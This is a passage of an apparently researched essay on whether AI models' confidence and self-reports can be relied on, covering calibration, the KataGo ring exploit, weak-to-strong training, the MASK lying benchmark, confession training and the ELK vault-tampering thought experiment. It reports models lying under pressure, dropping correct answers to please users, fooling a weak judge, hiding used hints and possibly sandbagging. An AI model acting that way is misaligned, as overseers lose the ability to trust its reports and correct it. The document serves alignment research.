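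Where formal checking works, it can take much less time than finding the proof. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Checking by people can be much slower. In late October, the company claimed a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page text while five physicists tried to confirm that it was correct.

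### Forecasts that events will settle

Forecasts also avoid a problem with ordinary tests, because a model can't have memorised an answer that did not exist when its training ended. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. All of the questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Always answering "no" would have been right for 60% of them.

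In the table, a model that gives "yes" a 10% chance counts as 90% confident in "no".

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share wrong at over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |

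Every model was overconfident, by 4.5 to 16 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Brier score, 0.227, but giving every question a 40% chance of "yes" would have scored 0.240.

Nel's main result is a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.120 for Claude, and he concludes that longer reasoning made calibration worse. The GPT-5.2 figure is probably wrong. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave "yes" less than 50% only once. It almost certainly reported confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have done the same on some questions. The table avoids most of this problem because 95% confidence counts as 95% in either case. GPT-5.2 is still overconfident by about 15 points, but no more so than Qwen.

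*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts about science by turning 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into several kinds of question. One kind required predicting whether a particular result would appear by a given date, with altered versions of real results included as wrong claims. Another required choosing which of four technical approaches would lead to the result.

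GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Both were well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.033 and 0.022. But when predicting whether a result would appear, all six models were close to chance, with accuracy between 45% and 53%, and all were overconfident, with ECEs between 0.16 and 0.31. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, calibration on the choice of approach was therefore a poor guide to calibration on whether a result would appear, even though both questions concerned the same advances.

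The near-chance accuracy may be weaker evidence about forecasting ability than it seems. GPT-5.4 got 49.1% right on advances from after its training data ended and 50.3% on earlier ones, so it did about as poorly even when the answer could have been in its training text. The hard part may be telling a real result from a slightly altered one. Either way, the models were overconfident, because they gave high confidence to answers that were right only about half the time.

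The models also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. Part of this comes from the researchers choosing only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a perfect forecaster would have given many of these advances a fair chance of taking until 2030, so its predictions would look too late on average.

Forecasts about the near future are also the easiest to collect. Nel's questions all resolved within 46 days of one another. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's twenty-year forecasts are calibrated has to wait twenty years, and by then the model will be long out of use. Using short-term forecasts as a substitute again assumes that the answers people can check are representative of the ones they cannot.

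### A superhuman player that was sure it was winning

The board game Go shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Go programs play far better than any person, so people can't reliably judge their moves. But the rules still determine who wins, so a program's confidence that it will win can be checked against the result.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, estimates its chance of winning at every turn. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opposing program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. The opponent played poorly in general, and amateurs could beat it. It won against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the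 ring.

KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of each game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes KataGo as still confident many moves after it had irreversibly lost. More computation helped, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

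Even a large sample of ordinary games would probably not have revealed this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Thousands of ordinary games could have supported a claim that KataGo's 99% estimates were accurate, which would have been true of those games. The failure occurred in a kind of position that rarely came up in KataGo's training, which was mostly self-play.

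KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training, the opponent used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that version when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

By 2024, developers had fixed particular attacks on KataGo, but none of the three defences tested in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) removed the underlying weakness. KataGo had continued training on ring positions, but a newly trained opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Nine rounds of alternately training attackers and defenders produced a program that beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the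 defender's compute, still won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. The paper also describes a separate attack in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing.

These opponents searched for failures on purpose, so the results don't show that superhuman systems are often confident and wrong in normal use. They do show that a system with superhuman skill, and accurate confidence in familiar situations, can be almost certain it is winning in a position that an amateur would recognise as lost. The final score exposed KataGo's error, but a similar 99% estimate on a question without a trusted answer could go uncorrected indefinitely.

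### Training on easy questions and weak labels

If people can't label hard questions, developers might train a model on easier ones and hope that what it learns carries over. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science, mathematics and trivia questions, with difficulty ranging from third-grade science to college courses. They compared three versions of a model on the hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training on either. The share of the benefit that easy questions provide is

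$$\frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}.$$

Hase and colleagues tested models on hard questions and measured what share of the gain from training on hard questions could be achieved by training on easy ones. If the untrained model gets 60% of the test questions right, training on hard questions raises this to 70% and training on easy ones raises it to 68%, the share is 80%. They usually found shares between 70% and 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Because the share is a ratio, it can be high even when both kinds of training add little. They also saw signs that the benefit of easy training may decline when the test questions are much harder than the training questions, which is the case that matters most for superhuman systems.

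*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It sorted questions into bins by difficulty and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one bin at a time. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin worked well for neighbouring bins, but performance fell quickly on harder ones. The two studies use different datasets and may both be right, because a model trained on easy questions can get much worse as questions get harder and still do nearly as well as one trained on hard questions. But they give little reason to assume that training on easy questions works however large the gap in difficulty.

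Burns and colleagues studied the supervisor's side of the problem, using a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, with some mistakes. They trained the large model on these flawed labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. They measured how far the large model closed the performance gap between the small model and that copy. If the small model gets 60%, the copy 90% and the large model 75%, the large model has closed half the gap.

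GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It closed nearly 80% when the training objective included a term that encouraged confident predictions. The results were poor for reward models, which predict people's ratings, and no method worked in every setting.

This is evidence that a strong model can use its own knowledge to correct a weak teacher, but it is weaker evidence about self-knowledge because the researchers measured accuracy. An objective that encourages confidence could raise accuracy while making the confidence less informative. The researchers also used the correct labels many times while improving their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks. Nobody could tell which methods were improvements on questions that never get a trusted answer.

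Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may not carry over to superhuman systems. First, future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, so they may learn what a human judge would say, including the judge's mistakes, more readily than a large model learns a small model's mistakes. Second, GPT-4's training text already included human-level answers to tasks like the ones they tested. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in training text in the same way, so it might be harder to draw out.

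*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that a strong model recovered a large share of the gap between its weak supervisor's performance and its own best performance when that gap was small, and a steadily smaller share as the supervisor got worse.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the calibration error of a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels. The bounds depend mainly on the supervisor and the training objective, so the strong model needs a well-calibrated supervisor, and too much training on the weak labels makes it copy their flaws. This suggests that, on the questions people are least able to judge, a superhuman system's calibration could depend on the calibration of the people supervising it.

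The other, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), trained a Qwen model to predict P(IK) using only ARC's grade-school science questions. It then tested the predictions on five other sets, including reading comprehension and maths word problems, and reports "a degree of generalization" across tasks and difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues also found partial transfer of P(IK) in their 2022 experiments. However, all five sets have answer keys, and people can answer every question in them.

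### Checks that need no answer key

Researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other without knowing the correct answers. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and gives its opposite 60%, the two add up to 140% instead of 100%, so at least one is off by 20 percentage points or more. A model also shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, or change its forecast because someone reworded the question.

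GPT-5.2's forecasts on the Kalshi questions failed a consistency check. The model answered "no" while giving "yes" a probability above 50%, a contradiction that was visible before any of the events had happened. It took more thought to identify the likely cause, a misreading of the prompt.

Another check compares a forecast with the forecasts that follow it. A calibrated forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of its later ones. Suppose it now says 99%, and let $x$ be the chance that it will later say 1% or less. Even if it says 100% in every other case,

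$$0.99 \le 0.01x + (1 - x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x \le \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1\%.$$

KataGo's estimates fell sharply from above 99% in most of its games against the trained opponent, so they would have failed this check even if nobody had known the final score. But the check worked only because the position on the board eventually made the loss obvious. If no such evidence appears, a model can stay 99% confident in a wrong answer indefinitely.

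Consistency is necessary for reliable confidence but not sufficient. A model that gives every claim a 50% chance will always give a claim and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%, but its confidence gives no information about which claims are wrong. A model with a coherent but false theory of some subject can also pass this test. Training a model to pass such checks can also make its errors harder to find, because its wrong answers will then agree with one another.

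### When models make the same mistakes

Researchers can also ask a second model to judge the first one's answers, but this gives useful evidence only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the answers they agree on are wrong about 1.2% of the time, but if they always err on the same questions, those answers are still wrong 10% of the time.

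| Overlap in their errors | Questions on which they agree | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half of each model's errors | 90% | 5.6% |
| All of them | 100% | 10% |

If the models' errors are independent, agreement is strong evidence that an answer is right. As their errors overlap more, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Someone without an answer key sees only how often the models agree, and could mistake a rise from 82% to 90% for an improvement.

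Different Go programs can share errors. Wang and colleagues' opponent, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People who learned the ring strategy did much better, and players have used it to beat those programs as well as FineArt and Sai. A second Go program asked to judge KataGo's position could therefore have had the same blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program whose opponent judges positions the same way has little reason to explore those that both misjudge.

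Language models share sources of error because developers train them on much of the same text, often with similar methods. Nel's five models, from five companies, were all overconfident about the Kalshi questions, so averaging their confidence would have left most of the overconfidence in place. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how much models' errors overlap. These measurements may underestimate the overlap on questions people can't check, where models can also share mistakes from human writing that nobody has been able to correct.

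## Whether models report what they know: honesty-based safety strategies

Premise 5 of the extrapolation argument is that what a model knows about itself either appears in its reports or can be read from its internals. Reports are simpler to use, because anyone can ask a model a question. An honesty-based safety strategy trains a system to state what it believes, including its doubts, and relies on those statements. For example, someone who can't check a million lines of code might ask the model that wrote them whether the code is safe.

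A model's reply could be wrong because the model doesn't know of a flaw or because it knows and doesn't say so, and better self-knowledge helps only in the first case.

### Knowing and saying

Suppose a model has written a program with a security flaw, and a person asks whether the program is safe.

| | Reports a flaw | Reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows of the flaw** | Honest warning | Lie |
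| **Does not know of it** | Lucky guess | Honest mistake |

Calibration research compares a model's confidence with whether its answer is right, so a model that gives 99% confidence that the flawed program is safe gets the same score whether it is lying or mistaken. Most calibration tests also use questions that give a model no reason to mislead anyone, so they provide little evidence about what it would report if it had one.

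In an invented example, two models each write 100 flawed programs, and each reports three-quarters of the flaws it knows about.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws it knows about | 80 | 96 |
| Flaws it reports | 60 | 72 |
| Flaws it knows about but hides | 20 | 24 |
| Flaws it does not know about | 20 | 4 |

The later model's reports are more useful, but it hides 24 of the 28 flaws it fails to report. Even with perfect self-knowledge, it would report only 75 flaws. To report more, it would have to be more honest.

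### Separating belief from statement

Several of the researchers who warned about safetywashing also built a test designed to separate lies from ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It treats a model's answer to a neutral question as the model's belief if the model answers related questions consistently.

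MASK has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. The model gets a prompt that puts pressure on it to misstate the fact.
2. The researchers ask it about the same fact three times without any pressure. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out what each reply claims, and a program compares the claims.

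*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts ask the model to produce disinformation, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Others press it to repeat an earlier falsehood, misstate a widely known fact, or hide from the user something it learned privately.

Evasive replies and cases in which the model has no consistent belief do not count as lies. The automatic scoring agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150 examples.

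Lie rates ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. No model in the main comparison was plainly honest on more than 46% of examples, because many replies were evasive.

Ren and colleagues then ranked 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. They compared this ranking with the models' rankings on other measures using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −100% (exactly reversed order) to 100% (the same order). Training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of the models' beliefs and −59.9% with their honesty scores.

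The negative figure does not establish that larger models are more willing to lie. The honesty score is the share of all examples without a lie, and a model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more opportunities to lie. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the facts they hold beliefs about. If the smaller model has beliefs about half the facts and the larger one about 90%, the smaller lies on 20% of all examples and the larger on 36%, so the larger model gets a lower honesty score.

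The data do support the weaker conclusion that scale alone did not make models honest. Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mainly to developers' design choices and further training. They tested models from early 2025 and earlier, so their results can't show how honest the leading systems of late 2026 are.

MASK also differs from the situation that an honesty-based strategy assumes, because in many of its examples someone wants the model to say something false, whereas a person overseeing a model wants the truth. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies, with wording meant to take it out of its role and remove the pressure. Its account of whether it had lied agreed with the automatic labels in 83.6% of the cases the test had marked as clearly honest or dishonest. So a model can often give an accurate account of a lie when the person asking doesn't want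 it to lie.

Instructions to be honest were less effective at preventing lies. Adding such an instruction to the prompt raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, and adjusting the models' internal representations raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. The models still told many lies with either method.

### Giving up a right answer

A model may also drop a correct answer because a user doubts it, even when no one asks it to say something false. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four leading models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged the answers with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. Some models abandoned correct answers, while others resisted the challenge and reported confidence that better matched their accuracy. The models' accuracy before the challenge did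 not explain the differences.

Saadat and Nemzer suggest that training on human ratings is partly responsible, because raters may prefer a model that politely backs down to one that stubbornly defends its answer. They cite Anthropic research in which people and reward models sometimes rated an agreeable wrong answer above a correct one.

Such retreats can be informative even when they make the answers worse. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and, when challenged, changes 30% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It gives up 24 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 68% even if it corrects all 12. But a third of the answers it changed were wrong, compared with an eighth of those it kept. The model has some sense of which answers are weak, but its habit of deferring to the user hides most of it.

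An overseer who signals the answer they expect may get that answer back. Asking neutrally reduces the problem, but people often don't realize that their wording suggests an answer.

### Training models to confess

If ordinary training gives models reasons to hide their faults, developers could reward admissions separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

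After the model answers a user, a further instruction asks it for a confession, which is a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so during training the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

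In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke rule-breaking, cheating and invented facts. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations it failed to confess would be 8.8% if it broke its instructions in half the cases, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

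According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. If so, confession training dealt with most of the lies and left the honest mistakes, which only better self-knowledge can reduce.

With this method, the trainer does not need to know whether the model broke a rule. The reward model judges whether the confession is complete and backed by evidence, and OpenAI theorizes that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that would convince the judge. To test this, the researchers had a weak model judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Over the same period its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation.

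That result is encouraging for human supervision of superhuman systems, where people would be the weaker judge. But the gap between GPT-5 and its weak judge may be much smaller than the gap between a superhuman system and a person. The theory depends on false stories being harder to write than true ones, and a more capable model would find it easier to write false stories that convince the same judge. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computation and data, and does not know whether the honesty will persist as it scales up training.

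The separate reward also removes only one reason to hide a fault. A developer who reads a confession may retrain or withdraw the model, so a model that cared about those outcomes could still have a reason not to confess. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it, and intends to combine them with other checks.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

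Even an honest report may add little if an observer could have worked out everything in it. Philosophers call a person's special knowledge of their own mind "privileged access". For example, you can tell you are hungry without watching your own behaviour.

A model may appear to know about itself without having access to its internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model reporting its own temperature setting. Other researchers found that the report followed the style of the text. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the real setting. A different model could infer the temperature from the same text just as well.

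*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) compares a model's predictions about itself with those of another model. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own replies, such as whether it would answer with an odd or even number, or what the second letter would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. They then tested both on kinds of question that had not appeared in training, without letting either write out its reasoning first.

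| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama 70B's replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Features of GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B would give in to a hint or challenge | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On simple features, each model predicted itself better than the other could, which suggests it had information about itself that was not in the training examples. More examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions partly followed, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The older GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than another model did.

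The advantage disappeared when the question was whether the model would give in to pressure, which matters more for honesty. It also did not extend to longer replies. Models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, any better than if they had always guessed the most common result.

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism that would explain this pattern. When asked for the second letter of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then report the "u". This could work for a single word, but a model can't produce a whole story internally before answering. The mechanism would also explain why the skill has little practical use so far, since running the model on the prompt gives the same information.

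### Replies to the evidence for introspection

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that when a model's predictions about itself are compared with another model's predictions about it, the two models should be as similar as possible. Otherwise, the first model might predict itself better only because the other learned differently. The study tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, none specially trained to predict itself.

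The researchers tested models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical. They compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly beyond chance (about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers predicted its own probabilities about as well as they predicted those of very similar models, such as a copy that started training from different random values. The larger models answered grammar questions more accurately but showed no special access to their own probabilities.

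Later tests have also produced negative results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two open models of about 8 billion parameters to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model got much better with training, but the other model judged the same claims equally well after being trained on them. In the tests covered by *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only the numerical codes of the words in the prompt matched the model's performance.

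Calibration depends on a particular kind of self-knowledge, information about whether the model's own answers are correct. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. Across all questions, the classifiers that used the other model's activations usually did as well.

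Pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, drawn from a set of three, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. An outsider could therefore predict another model's results well by judging its own chances. When Ashuach and colleagues kept only the questions on which the models' results differed, the insider had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. The overall pattern was the same for a model with 32 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when each of two models of equal size had a small but real sense of which trivia questions it could answer and the other could not.

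The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) called the evidence for privileged access mixed. The positive results mostly concern simple facts, such as a one-word reply or whether the model remembers something. The evidence is weakest for long replies, reasoning and sensitivity to pressure, where people would most want a reliable account. The survey also describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

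An outside predictor that forecasts a model's behaviour as well as the model itself does could help with safety, because it has no obvious reason to protect the model. But it has to learn from records of the model's behaviour, and on tasks whose results nobody can judge, those records would not show when the model had been wrong.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Researchers usually don't know what is happening inside a model, so they can't directly check its account of its internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by inserting something into the model himself, so he knew what was there.

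Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as it read a request to talk about a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it replied. A trial succeeded only if the reply was coherent, reported a thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept.

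Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported injected thoughts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. When nothing was injected, Anthropic's released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. The injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so its reports did not just reflect a general tendency to agree.

Reports of an injected thought were therefore much more informative than denials. If half of all trials contained an injection and the model detected 20% of them without false alarms, all of its "yes" answers would be correct, but only about 56% of its "no" answers would be. Developers who used such reports for safety could act on a warning, but could not conclude from the lack of one that a model was safe.

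Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The two most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but capability and success were not strongly linked among the others. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained not to refuse sometimes did better. The base models he tested reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends the experiment to open models and traces the ability to post-training. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the OLMo family, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, training on example replies did not produce the ability. It first appeared after training on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected.

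Post-training also seems to suppress the reports. When the researchers removed from Gemma an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, its detection rate for injected thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts and internal states, and so deny an injected thought even when their internals register it. A model can thus fail to report what it registers without trying to deceive.

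This kind of post-training has a better effect here than on calibration, which it usually damages. The trend between model generations therefore also depends on what developers train models to say about themselves. Injecting a concept is a very artificial test, however. When Opus 4.1 was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injection, it gave signs of awareness in two of 50 trials. Lindsey doesn't know how the results would carry over to ordinary use, and a model that notices an injected concept of dust might still miss a flaw in its own reasoning.

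### Acting on self-knowledge without reporting it

Researchers can observe what a model chooses instead of relying on what it says. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the LessWrong forum, describes two games that use this approach.

In one game, a model sees examples of a teammate's past answers, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. A model that knows its limits should pass on the questions it would get wrong. The score is the correlation between these choices and whether the model had answered correctly in an earlier test, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect choices. The best score was 0.32. If a model were right on half the questions and passed on half, a score of 0.32 would mean it made the right choice about 66% of the time.

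Larger and newer models tended to do better, even after the researchers controlled for some surface clues such as question length. Results also differed widely between developers. Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest, and Gemini models did worse. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. The researchers think post-training is partly responsible.

The other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The researchers show it a multiple-choice question from an earlier test, tell it that its previous answer was wrong without revealing what that answer was, and ask for a different one. A model that could predict what it would normally choose would pick something else.

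Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answer, so the researchers subtracted how often models changed their answers when told only that the earlier response had been lost. Newer and larger models again did better, but the best changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have. Some may have succeeded just by making their choices more random. GPT-4.1 showed the clearest signs of self-prediction, because it often switched to its second choice and its choices became less random.

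These results are consistent with the gap between confidence and introspection in the other studies. A model can usefully estimate whether it is likely to be right without being able to predict what it will say. Honesty-based strategies for question answering need only that estimate. Asking a system how it would behave in a new situation requires it to predict its own behavior, which is harder and which models have shown much less ability to do.

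### Two effects of better self-knowledge

In an honest system, better self-knowledge makes reports more informative and abstention more useful. If a system could tell its right answers from its wrong ones as well as the hypothetical Model B can, it could decline only the questions it would get wrong. Confessions would improve too, because most of the missed confessions OpenAI found involved mistakes the model had not noticed. Calibration rewards can help train self-knowledge where an answer key exists.

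The same ability would also help a system with bad aims. An agent that can foresee failure can better choose when to act and so avoid detection. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-prediction currently limits several such risks, but warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models. Lindsey suggests that introspection could support more advanced deception. Binder and colleagues found that training models in self-prediction did not clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves or to underperform on purpose.

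Developers therefore can't treat better self-knowledge as a safety improvement without evidence of how a system uses it. They would need to measure honesty separately, including when the system has a reason to mislead. They would also need to treat the absence of visible failures as weaker evidence that a system's aims are good. An overconfident system with bad aims is likely to attempt things it can't do and fail where people can see it, but one that knew its limits would fail less often.

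## Reading knowledge from inside the model: latent-knowledge strategies

Premise 5 can still hold when models don't report what they know, as long as researchers can read that knowledge from the models' internals. Someone who can't check a million lines of code would then not have to rely on the model's report that the code is safe. But people have to build the tool that reads the internals and decide what counts as a correct reading, which is hardest for questions they can't answer themselves.

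### The guarded diamond

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) pose the problem with an imagined vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its predictor predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a planned sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for action sequences they would approve.

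Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Both lead to footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate them equally. But the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict what the camera would show afterwards. Extra cameras help only while the system can't fool them all, and Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

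Developers would prefer to ask the predictor. They could add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, then hope that it also answers honestly about scenes people can't follow.

This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator puts the information the predictor has computed into human terms, while the human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

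| Scene | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training scenes are all like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and so have the same training loss. But if people mislabel 20 of 1,000 scenes, a perfect direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and a perfect human simulator with none, so training favours the simulator.

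### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by alternating between two roles. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible case in which that method still produces a bad reporter.

The builder might have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the scenes. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, and the operator exploits one that an observer hasn't thought of. The observer will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates someone who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would fit the labels but still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

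The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more science before they write the labels. But ordinary training might produce some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process people can follow, so the vault system could still know things they don't. If people instead adopted whatever model of the world predicts best, that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and they could no longer use it to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch.

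A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the third row of the table. The human simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what really happened, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't show how often it would. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method suited to human-level systems might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to replace it. They say it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would produce.

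### Why rising scores fit both reporters

P(True) is a simple reporter. Kadavath and colleagues scored it against answers that people accept as right, and the two reporters mostly agree on such questions.

Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false items and the answer key is wrong about 50 of them. A perfect direct translator would agree with the key on 95% of items and a perfect human simulator on 100%. If three models of increasing size agree with the key on 80%, 85% and 90%, they could be approaching either reporter. A model can score above 95% only by matching some of the key's mistakes.

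Training on text also rewards a model for predicting what people write, and larger models do this better. A larger model could therefore be a better direct translator or a better human simulator, and the upward trend in P(True) doesn't distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that they know the labelers answered incorrectly.

### Probes and the effect of size

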